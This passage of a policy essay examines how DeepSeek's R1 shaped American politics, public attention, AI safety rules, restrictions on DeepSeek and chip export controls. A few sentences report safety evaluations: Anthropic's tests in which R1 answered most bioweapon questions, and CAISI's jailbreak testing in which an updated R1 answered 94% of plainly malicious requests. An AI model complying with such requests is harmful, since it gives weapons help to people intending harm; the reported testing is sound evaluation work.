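There is better evidence that R1 changed views of how close China was. Axios reported that DeepSeek's models had shaken a consensus that the United States had a strong lead. Before R1, politicians usually warned that China might overtake America if America failed to act. After R1, Schumer said that China was already catching up, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called R1 "a wake-up call for us that we've got to step up our game", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. But Trump and Vance continued to describe America as the leader. They may have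 been more worried in private, or thought that a president and vice president shouldn't advertise a rival's success.

R1 did not lead politicians to agree on a policy:

- Trump and Sacks connected it with removing rules on AI companies.
- Schumer wanted Congress to pass legislation and make "the investments necessary for the U.S. to win".
- Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to cut off trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research. Han, in *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts*, describes it as one of the most expansive proposals in Congress.
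- The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider tighter chip controls.

Some of these proposals conflict. Schumer wanted the federal government to do more about AI, while Trump wanted it to interfere less. Trump also welcomed cheap AI as good for business, but many in Congress saw DeepSeek as a security problem. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, predicted this division, telling Meyer that national security officials would be less positive about DeepSeek than people interested in the technology itself.

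Trump and Schumer both used R1 to argue for things they already wanted. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order a week before he mentioned DeepSeek, and Schumer said R1 was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress.

Schumer's emphasis may have changed, however. In late 2023 he organized a series of Senate meetings with outside experts. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, published by the Senate Democrats, records that one day's meetings covered AI "doomsday scenarios" in the morning and national security in the afternoon. His Sputnik speech of January 2025 doesn't mention safety. But his interest in innovation wasn't new. He had already called it "our north star for AI" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, where he also said that government had to be involved.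 The 2025 speech was also short and about one day's news, so it is weak evidence that he had stopped caring about safety.

### How long the public paid attention

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez) measures the public reaction more precisely, though only on one social network. The study identified groups of users through "starter packs", which are lists of recommended accounts on a subject, and counted their posts from January 2025 to August 2026 that named any of five families of AI models.

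Posts about DeepSeek peaked in the week of the R1 shock, at a higher level than posts about any of the other four reached. They then fell to a low level and remained flat. Posts about Claude rose in early 2026 and stayed high.

Interest in R1 varied a lot by field. The table shows what share of users in some of the groups mentioned DeepSeek between 1 January and 1 March 2025.

| Group | Users | Mentioned DeepSeek |
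|---|---|---|
| General interest in AI | 1,322 | 21.1% |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% |
| Political science | 3,060 | 4.0% |
| Marine biology | 1,049 | 0.4% |

Activity rose slightly in the groups closest to AI soon after the release on 20 January. The other groups mostly did not react until the 27th. In nearly all the groups with enough data, the number of active users peaked around midday on the 28th. The study counts a user as active for 24 hours after each post, so posting itself must have peaked somewhat earlier.

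The researchers also asked whether users were reacting to the news directly or picking up the subject from accounts they followed. They borrowed a model from epidemiology, in which:

R₀ = (β ÷ γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which one active account draws in a follower, γ is the rate at which active users lose interest, and λ measures how strongly the group's follower network can amplify a topic. If R₀ is above 1, discussion can grow through the network without further news. To measure the direct reaction separately, they looked at users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek.

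Economists reacted more strongly to the headlines than political scientists did, but they did less to keep the conversation going among themselves. On 27 January, economists took up the subject in direct response to the news at 342 times their usual rate, compared with about 110 times for political scientists. But their R₀, which measures how much discussion within a group prompts more discussion, was only 1.03, while that of political scientists peaked at 1.28.

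The study is weak evidence about voters because its users chose Bluesky and appeared on lists for particular interests. It also included only posts that named DeepSeek, so someone who stopped writing about DeepSeek but still worried about China would appear to have lost interest.

Polls suggest that most Americans didn't want to give up safety rules for speed, before or after R1. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, and found that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In spring 2025, a few months after R1, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

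These polls asked different questions, so the change from 72% to 80% doesn't show that support for caution grew. But only 9% chose speed, which is hard to explain if R1 had persuaded the public to race. Gallup conducted its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had no obvious reason to want this result, since it is the successor to the national security commission that had warned about China in 2021.

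### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularized the comparison to Sputnik when he posted, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (quoted in full in Steidler, *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*). Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate soon afterwards.

The Sputnik comparison describes the American reaction well. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a rival that many Americans had underestimated, and it changed their beliefs about Soviet technology much faster than it changed the balance of power. R1 had a similar effect, since the training cost figure that alarmed people was already a month old.

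The Sputnik comparison is a poor description of who was ahead. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas OpenAI previewed o1 a little over four months before R1 was released. R1 is more like Explorer 1, the first American satellite, which launched just under four months after Sputnik and isn't remembered as proof that the United States had taken the lead.

Sputnik also frightened Americans because the Soviet Union had launched it on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons, which showed that American cities were within range. R1 could help a hostile government, but its release revealed no comparable military threat. Soviet engineers also kept their rocket designs secret, while DeepSeek published its method and let American companies download the model.

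Zakaria argues in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that R1 was in some ways a bigger event than Sputnik. Sputnik came from a government space program, and few people thought the wider Soviet economy was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek is a private company, so its success might indicate broader strength in Chinese technology. This is a reasonable argument for taking Chinese companies seriously, though one company is a small sample.

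CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects the Sputnik label because R1 wasn't an isolated event. Shortly before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match o1. CSIS suspects that the Chinese government coordinated the releases, which is possible, but companies also have ordinary reasons to announce products before a long holiday.

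The Sputnik comparison is useful to people who want the government to act quickly. After 1957 Congress created NASA and paid for a large expansion of science education, so a politician who mentions Sputnik is usually asking for money or quick action. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which could benefit from public support and lighter regulation. These interests don't make the comparison wrong, but some American fears from the Sputnik period were mistaken. John F. Kennedy and other politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and this "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 election. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

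### Is there really a race?

People who think the race is real have strong evidence. Chinese and American companies compete for the same customers, and their models have reached similar scores on the same tests within months of each other. Steidler notes that China's government has committed to leading the world in AI by 2030. The R Street Institute treats technological advantage as a source of national strength and argues that American policy must adjust to a formidable competitor. If AI improves weapons, intelligence work and scientific research, a government has good reason to care whether its rival has better AI.

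Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create the evidence for it. They cite the H800, a chip that existed only because of American export controls. American officials took DeepSeek's success with the chip as evidence that the controls were leaking and needed strengthening, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that the controls had failed. Ordinary users often had other concerns. Discussion of the chips on Reddit was largely about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu who admired DeepSeek noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

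Liu and Widder's comparison is good evidence that officials fit the same facts into opposite national stories. But their further conclusion, that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes", doesn't follow. Politicians can exaggerate a real rivalry for their own purposes, and people can measure the gap between American and Chinese models, even if they disagree about how many months it is.

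Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, as Schumer seems to believe, even a short lead could matter enormously. But if the second country can catch up soon afterwards, rushing to be first gains less and may not justify much additional risk. R1 is some evidence that catching up quickly is possible, because a Chinese company reproduced much of o1's ability within months and then released the result for free. It doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows yet whether AGI would be as easy to copy.

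### Racing and talking in 2026

American politicians kept describing AI as a race with China long after the burst of interest in DeepSeek had faded. In December 2025, when Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to China, Schumer accused him of "selling out America". The introduction to *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision To Allow Sales* warns that the sales would help China "beat the U.S. in the AI race". Democrats were now using the language of competition against Trump, who had himself called for "competing to win". After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, people in Washington and Silicon Valley again asked who was winning, according to Liu and Widder.

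The two governments were also talking about AI, as they had before R1. Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in November 2023 to begin talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The presidents were due to meet again in mid-November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Liu and Widder expected the discussion of AI to continue.

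## Did R1 change American rules on AI safety?

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Over the next year his administration dropped or weakened several other AI policies, often while talking about a race with China. These changes were probably not all reactions to DeepSeek, since its name appears in none of the official texts and most of the changes had roots in 2023 or 2024.

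| Action | Date | What came before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | Trump promised it in December 2023 |
| Trump's own AI order | 23 January 2025 | The Republican platform of July 2024 outlined it |
| Refusal to sign the Paris declaration | 11 February 2025 | Trump had long distrusted international agreements |
| House vote to block state AI laws for ten years | 22 May 2025 | A House task force discussed overriding state laws in December 2024 |
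| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute | 3 June 2025 | Republicans had promised to undo Biden's AI policy |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Trump ordered it four days before the market fall |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | The same task force discussion |

### The two January orders

Biden's order of October 2023 mostly told federal agencies what to do, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, as Defense One (2024) reported. It did not require them to pass any test, and American developers did not need federal permission to release a model. By revoking the order, Trump removed a source of information for the government.

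Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Competition with China was already an argument against regulation before R1. Marc Andreessen worried about Americans hamstringing themselves "while China lights up on this" when he explained that summer why he supported Trump, Fortune (2024) reported.

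Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's AI order, which is the 59th of 78 revocations listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons he gave there concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not China.

Trump's second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 January. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". It also called for an action plan within 180 days. The order mentions neither "DeepSeek" nor "China". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), describes Trump as "fulfilling his promise".

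Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation on Monday. He called the new order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

The order of 23 January did what Trump had promised 13 months before R1's release. Somebody in the White House may have read about R1 by then, but R1 couldn't have caused the promise, and nothing in the order needs R1 to explain it. When David Sacks claimed the following week that R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's rules, he may have believed it, but he was justifying a decision after the fact.

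R1 did expose a weakness in Biden's order, though it wasn't the one Sacks had in mind. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the computing used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, about two to process the token and four to calculate how to correct the model. For V3, the model underneath R1, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. R1's later training added little. An American company that copied DeepSeek's published method could therefore have built a model close to o1 without having to report anything. This is a good argument for a better threshold, but Trump and Sacks used R1 to argue against having any such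 rule.

### Paris and the AI Safety Institute

At the Paris summit on 11 February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The summit came two weeks after the market shock, so R1 could have played a part, but Vance's speech there didn't mention DeepSeek.

Other explanations fit at least as well. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so his refusal to sign a declaration about inclusion and sustainability was unsurprising. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

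The Paris declaration also set no limits on training or releasing models, so refusing to sign it gave up very little safety. The change in attitude matters more. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, Biden's government and China both signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But Americans elected a different president between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

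The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. It became politically vulnerable when Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI policy. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

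CAISI kept the voluntary testing and still covered cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden "backdoors" in them. R1 plausibly prompted that addition, because few Americans had used a Chinese model before DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan by 15 March, according to Just Security. It received more than 10,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed R1 at length in their submissions and drew nearly opposite lessons from it about safety rules.

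OpenAI (2025) said R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", but that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force the company to manipulate its models.

Anthropic (2025) focused more on what R1 would tell a user. In the company's own tests, R1 "complied with answering most biological weaponization questions", even when the person asking clearly meant harm. Anthropic also conceded that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". R1 wasn't yet good enough for its help with a weapon to matter, but a later model released in the same way might be.

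| | OpenAI, 13 March | Anthropic, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| What R1 showed | The American lead is small | The government must be able to test new models quickly |
| Main danger | Chinese state influence and access to users' data | Future models that help people make weapons |
| Safety testing | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | More government testing now, compulsory tests if the evidence shows critical risks |
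| AI Safety Institute | Perhaps "reimagining" it | Preserve it |
| Other requests | Override state laws on frontier safety; protect training on copyrighted works | Tighter chip controls; stronger security at AI companies |

OpenAI wanted companies that cooperated with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that such laws would burden only the American side of the race, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also argued that R1 showed America had little lead to lose.

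The point about enforcement is reasonable, since a state can fine a company in San Francisco but can do little about a file that anyone can download from China. The rest of the argument is weaker, because R1 was not evidence that state laws had slowed any American developer. OpenAI's example was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test large models for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024, so it never took effect.

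OpenAI used R1 in much the same way when arguing about copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". But nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much copyrighted material contributed to R1.

The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of presenting protectionism as a defense of democracy, and compared its treatment of DeepSeek with the earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. The criticism of OpenAI's motive is fair, since the company was asking the government to restrict a much cheaper competitor. But the paper overstates the request when it describes a ban on Chinese models across all friendly countries. OpenAI listed a ban among possible security requirements for data centers in those countries, and aimed it at models that violate privacy or create security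 risks.

Both companies had wanted most of these things before R1, which gave them a new example to cite. OpenAI told the White House that its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, with an update on copyright. It had first published the blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. Anthropic cited its own October 2024 essay on regulation for the idea of compulsory testing.

Anthropic kept using that example. In June, Jack Clark (2025), one of its founders, told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek's models "exhibit the same risks" as American ones but lack the protections. This claim was stronger than the one in March, although DeepSeek had released an improved R1 in the meantime. In written answers after the hearing, Anthropic (2025) asked Congress to make CAISI permanent.

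### The AI Action Plan

The 180 days that Trump had allowed for the plan ended on 22 July 2025, and the administration published it the next day. R1 therefore did not affect whether or when the plan appeared. R1 could have influenced the contents, since officials wrote them after the shock and after reading the companies' submissions.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Sacks co-wrote, opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It traces its origin to the January order and quotes Vance's Paris speech, but it doesn't mention DeepSeek. It proposes removing federal rules that hinder AI and steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules.

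But the plan also contains a good deal about safety. According to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI policies, officials wanted:

- CAISI to test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
- research on why models behave as they do and how to control them
- federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers

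The plan called for the DNA rule to be compulsory and enforced, but left the testing of AI models voluntary, since CAISI would do it "in partnership with" the developers. Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on testing and wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It still wanted transparency rules, which the plan didn't include.

R1's influence is clearest in the plan's parts on Chinese models. The plan told CAISI to check these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to study their security flaws and how widely Americans used them. None of this was in the January order. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, interprets the censorship tests as a response to the growing popularity of Chinese developers. DeepSeek was by far the best known of those developers in early 2025,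 so R1 is a likely cause, though the plan doesn't name it.

CAISI's next steps support this reading. Its first published evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered three from DeepSeek, including R1. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, an updated version of R1 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. So R1 probably led the government to do more safety testing, but of a foreign company's models.

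### State laws

Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety, so most binding rules came from the states. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a provision barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of the ban often argued that 50 sets of rules would help China win. R1 may have made that argument more persuasive, because a four-month lead sounds easier to lose than a longer one. In this case, the argument could have influenced votes as well as justified them, since politicians were using it before they voted. But representatives were voting on the whole tax bill, so the House result is weak evidence of what they thought about AI. When senators voted on the ban by itself, almost all of them rejected it.

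Supporters kept trying to block state AI laws. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* described the plan's funding threat as "another attempt" to stop state regulation. Republican leaders failed to get a ban into the annual defense bill that autumn. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. He wrote of a race with adversaries but didn't name DeepSeek. But an executive order can't cancel state laws, and in March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress for a statute that would.

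Meanwhile, states passed the kind of law the ban was meant to prevent. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law a few days after Trump's December order, and Illinois has passed one too.

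These laws are good evidence that fear of China did not make safety rules politically impossible. California rejected a safety bill before R1's release and passed one afterward, even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and so had the most to lose if regulation let China win the AI race.

SB 53, the bill that passed, was much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and let the state sue those that failed to take reasonable care. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom had already rejected the stricter approach four months before R1 came out, though R1 might have made California more cautious about regulating. SB 53 also uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, so legislators didn't apply the one lesson R1 offered about safety rules.

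All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so their laws don't show how R1 affected Republicans in Washington. Josh Hawley's bills are better evidence. He introduced one to separate American and Chinese AI two days after the market fall, and in September 2025 he joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing compulsory federal testing of advanced models. He evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and regulating American companies.

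### Measures against DeepSeek itself

R1's clearest effect on American rules was a series of restrictions on using DeepSeek. The first bans came within days of the chatbot becoming popular. Governments had no reason to ban it earlier, when hardly anyone used it.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, and that the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use it. *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Navy and the states of New York, Tennessee and Virginia also imposed restrictions. These were mostly instructions to government employees, which an agency head or governor can issue quickly.

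Congress acted more slowly and chose the narrower measures. The Senate sent Hawley's sweeping bill to the Judiciary Committee and never voted on it. In February 2025, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It didn't pass on its own, but the defense authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems. Congress also restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems.

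The broadest restriction is the Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and the department announced it in the Federal Register on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, as MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* explains. Agencies could ask for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

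Mullin acted under a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. A council of several agencies studies a supplier and recommends action, and then one of three departments issues the order for its part of the government. *Off the Supply Chain*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the first such order came only in September 2025 and concerned the software company Acronis. The legal power therefore existed long before R1, but the government had barely used it.

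Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek collects personal information, stores it on servers in China and could be required to give it to the Chinese government. These are serious concerns about the app, but they don't apply to a copy of R1 that an American company runs on its own computers. The order still covers products built on such copies.

For those products, the department relies on the possibility that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The supporting evidence TechRadar quotes is research that found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the model. CAISI's tests would have been more relevant because they examined the models directly. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) quotes the department describing DeepSeek as "privately owned", which fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that the Chinese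 state controls it.

R1 was necessary for these restrictions but didn't make them inevitable. American officials were already suspicious of Chinese technology after Huawei and TikTok, and an equally popular French model would probably not have met the same response. The Trump administration also didn't always choose the toughest option. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, it held off adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist in June 2026, five weeks before Mullin signed his order, according to the press report relayed in Cobrapost's *US Holds Off Blacklisting China's DeepSeek, 100 Firms Deemed Security Risks* (2026).

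## Did R1 lead to tighter or looser chip export controls?

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since R1 was released. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nine months later it opened the way for sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' rental of American chips in other countries, which had been largely unrestricted until then. People on every side of these decisions cited DeepSeek. R1 probably contributed to the H20 restriction, but the evidence that it influenced the other decisions is much weaker.

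### The rules in force in January 2025

The first broad US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The controls covered powerful chips and the equipment for making them, since otherwise Chinese factories could have produced replacements.

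BIS rates chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for data. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had slower connections, and sold it to China legally. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with a test of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. The H800 failed the new test,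 so Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400.

On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have rationed advanced chips around the world. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, describe its three tiers:

- Eighteen countries could buy without limits.
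- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off.
- Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It could double this by adopting controls like America's.

Approved American cloud companies could build beyond a country's quota, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May. It hardly changed what Nvidia could sell directly to China. It was mainly meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep those countries dependent on American suppliers.

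### DeepSeek's chips

The figure of 50,000 chips that Amodei cited came from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, he said the total included about 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek has not confirmed either number.

| Chip | TPP | Sale to China without a license | What DeepSeek had |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Until 2022 | Used in smaller experiments, by its own account |
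| H100 | about 15,800 | Never | Perhaps 10,000 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Until October 2023 | 2,048 used to train V3, by its own account, and perhaps many more |
| H20 | about 2,400 | Until April 2025 | An unknown number |

Any H100s must have reached DeepSeek through smugglers or a company outside China. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the export rules. DeepSeek wouldn't have needed smuggled chips for the training it described, since Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for much of 2023.

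R1 was a poor test of the export rules that existed when it came out. The diffusion rule was a week old and had not taken effect, and the 2023 rule did not affect H800s already in China. R1 mainly showed what a good team could do with chips that the 2022 rule had allowed.

Chip export controls take time to work because they stop a company from buying more chips but don't take away the ones it already has. Suppose a Chinese company owns 50,000 chips when sales stop, and an American competitor owns 100,000 and doubles its stock every year. After two years, the American company has eight times as many chips as the Chinese one. If each generation of models needs a larger cluster, the Chinese company may keep up for one generation and struggle with the next.

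Slow rule-making adds to the delay. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The press had by then been reporting on the plan for six months, and Goujon and colleagues say this gave the Chinese chipmaker Huawei ample time to stockpile the memory.

### What R1 implied for the controls

Amodei argued that R1 made export controls more important. He expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he expected building it to take millions of chips. More efficient training wouldn't reduce that number, he argued, because companies would use the savings to train better models. He thought a Chinese company could smuggle $1 billion worth of chips, but that $100 billion worth would be very hard to hide. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies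 would have such AI, at least for a while.

This answers the claim that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips proved the controls had failed, since he didn't think the controls were meant to stop purchases on that scale. But some of his evidence would have supported his view whichever chips DeepSeek owned. He treated its legal chips as the result of loopholes that the government was closing, and its small number of H100s as a sign that enforcement worked.

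Gregory Allen, who directs an AI center at the Washington research institute CSIS, also wanted tighter controls but expected less from them. He made his case in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). According to WorldECR (2025), he concluded that even the strictest controls could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead. He also thought the United States had used up "all the margin for sloppy implementation". At a House hearing in April 2025, reported by CyberScoop, he asked where China's industry might have been under a different American policy. That is the right comparison, because R1's quality alone doesn't show how much better DeepSeek would have done with fewer restrictions.

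Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. It argues that "scarcity fosters innovation". American companies with plenty of chips have little reason to economize, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't solve problems simply by adding more. The article also predicts that China will eventually produce leading chips, giving its engineers plentiful computing power as well as very efficient methods. It therefore recommends investment and light regulation at home over attempts to hold China back.

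The weak point in this argument is that DeepSeek published its efficient methods, so American companies could combine them with far more chips. Goujon and colleagues expected American developers to do this and use the savings to build larger models. Brookings also assumes that DeepSeek would have been less inventive with more chips. Amodei disagreed, because he thought DeepSeek had been nearly as well supplied with chips as American companies and simply had very talented engineers.

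Nvidia and some American officials argued that if Chinese companies couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, which could then spend the money on improving its chips and software. They also argued that continued sales would help fund American research, keep Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's tools, and let the United States threaten to withhold the chips later.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would end by 2030. Huawei's limited production also weakens Nvidia's argument. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated it at about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, selling Nvidia chips to China would give China more chips without taking many customers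 from Huawei. The commercial argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Huawei may be able to produce many more chips.

### Would an American lead reduce the race?

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, reminded Amodei that AI safety advocates, including Amodei, had warned for years about the dangers of racing. Amodei replied that the most dangerous race was one between equals. If China and the United States were evenly matched, he said, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. Opponents of any American safety law could also object that China would jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct".

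Amodei argued that a lead would allow more caution. If the United States were two years ahead, for example, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. It could also build a lead by moving faster, but that would leave less time for care. Slowing China with chip controls would avoid some of this trade-off. Amodei preferred this to relying on an agreement, because a government can bind competing American companies with the same law, but nobody can impose a law on both China and the United States. He admitted that his approach "may be futile".

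The reasoning is sound if the lead is large and someone makes companies use part of it for safety, but neither condition held. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a six-month pause would have used up nearly all of the lead. American companies were also competing with each other, and Congress had passed no law requiring them to slow down together.

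In the interview, Amodei treated the lead as time for safety work, but in the essay he hoped that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a commanding and lasting one. A Chinese official who read the essay would have good reason to try harder to catch up.

### What evidence would separate these views?

DeepSeek's statements show that the controls affected it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Goujon and colleagues report that DeepSeek said limited access to chips significantly impeded its progress. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports similar complaints from executives at Alibaba and Tencent. These companies had some reason to exaggerate, since shortages excuse slow progress and make their successes more impressive, but the complaints began before R1.

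The statements are evidence against the view that the controls did nothing. They are also in some tension with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than its American competitors. But they don't show whether Allen or Brookings is right, because a shortage could have both slowed DeepSeek's research and pushed it to be efficient.

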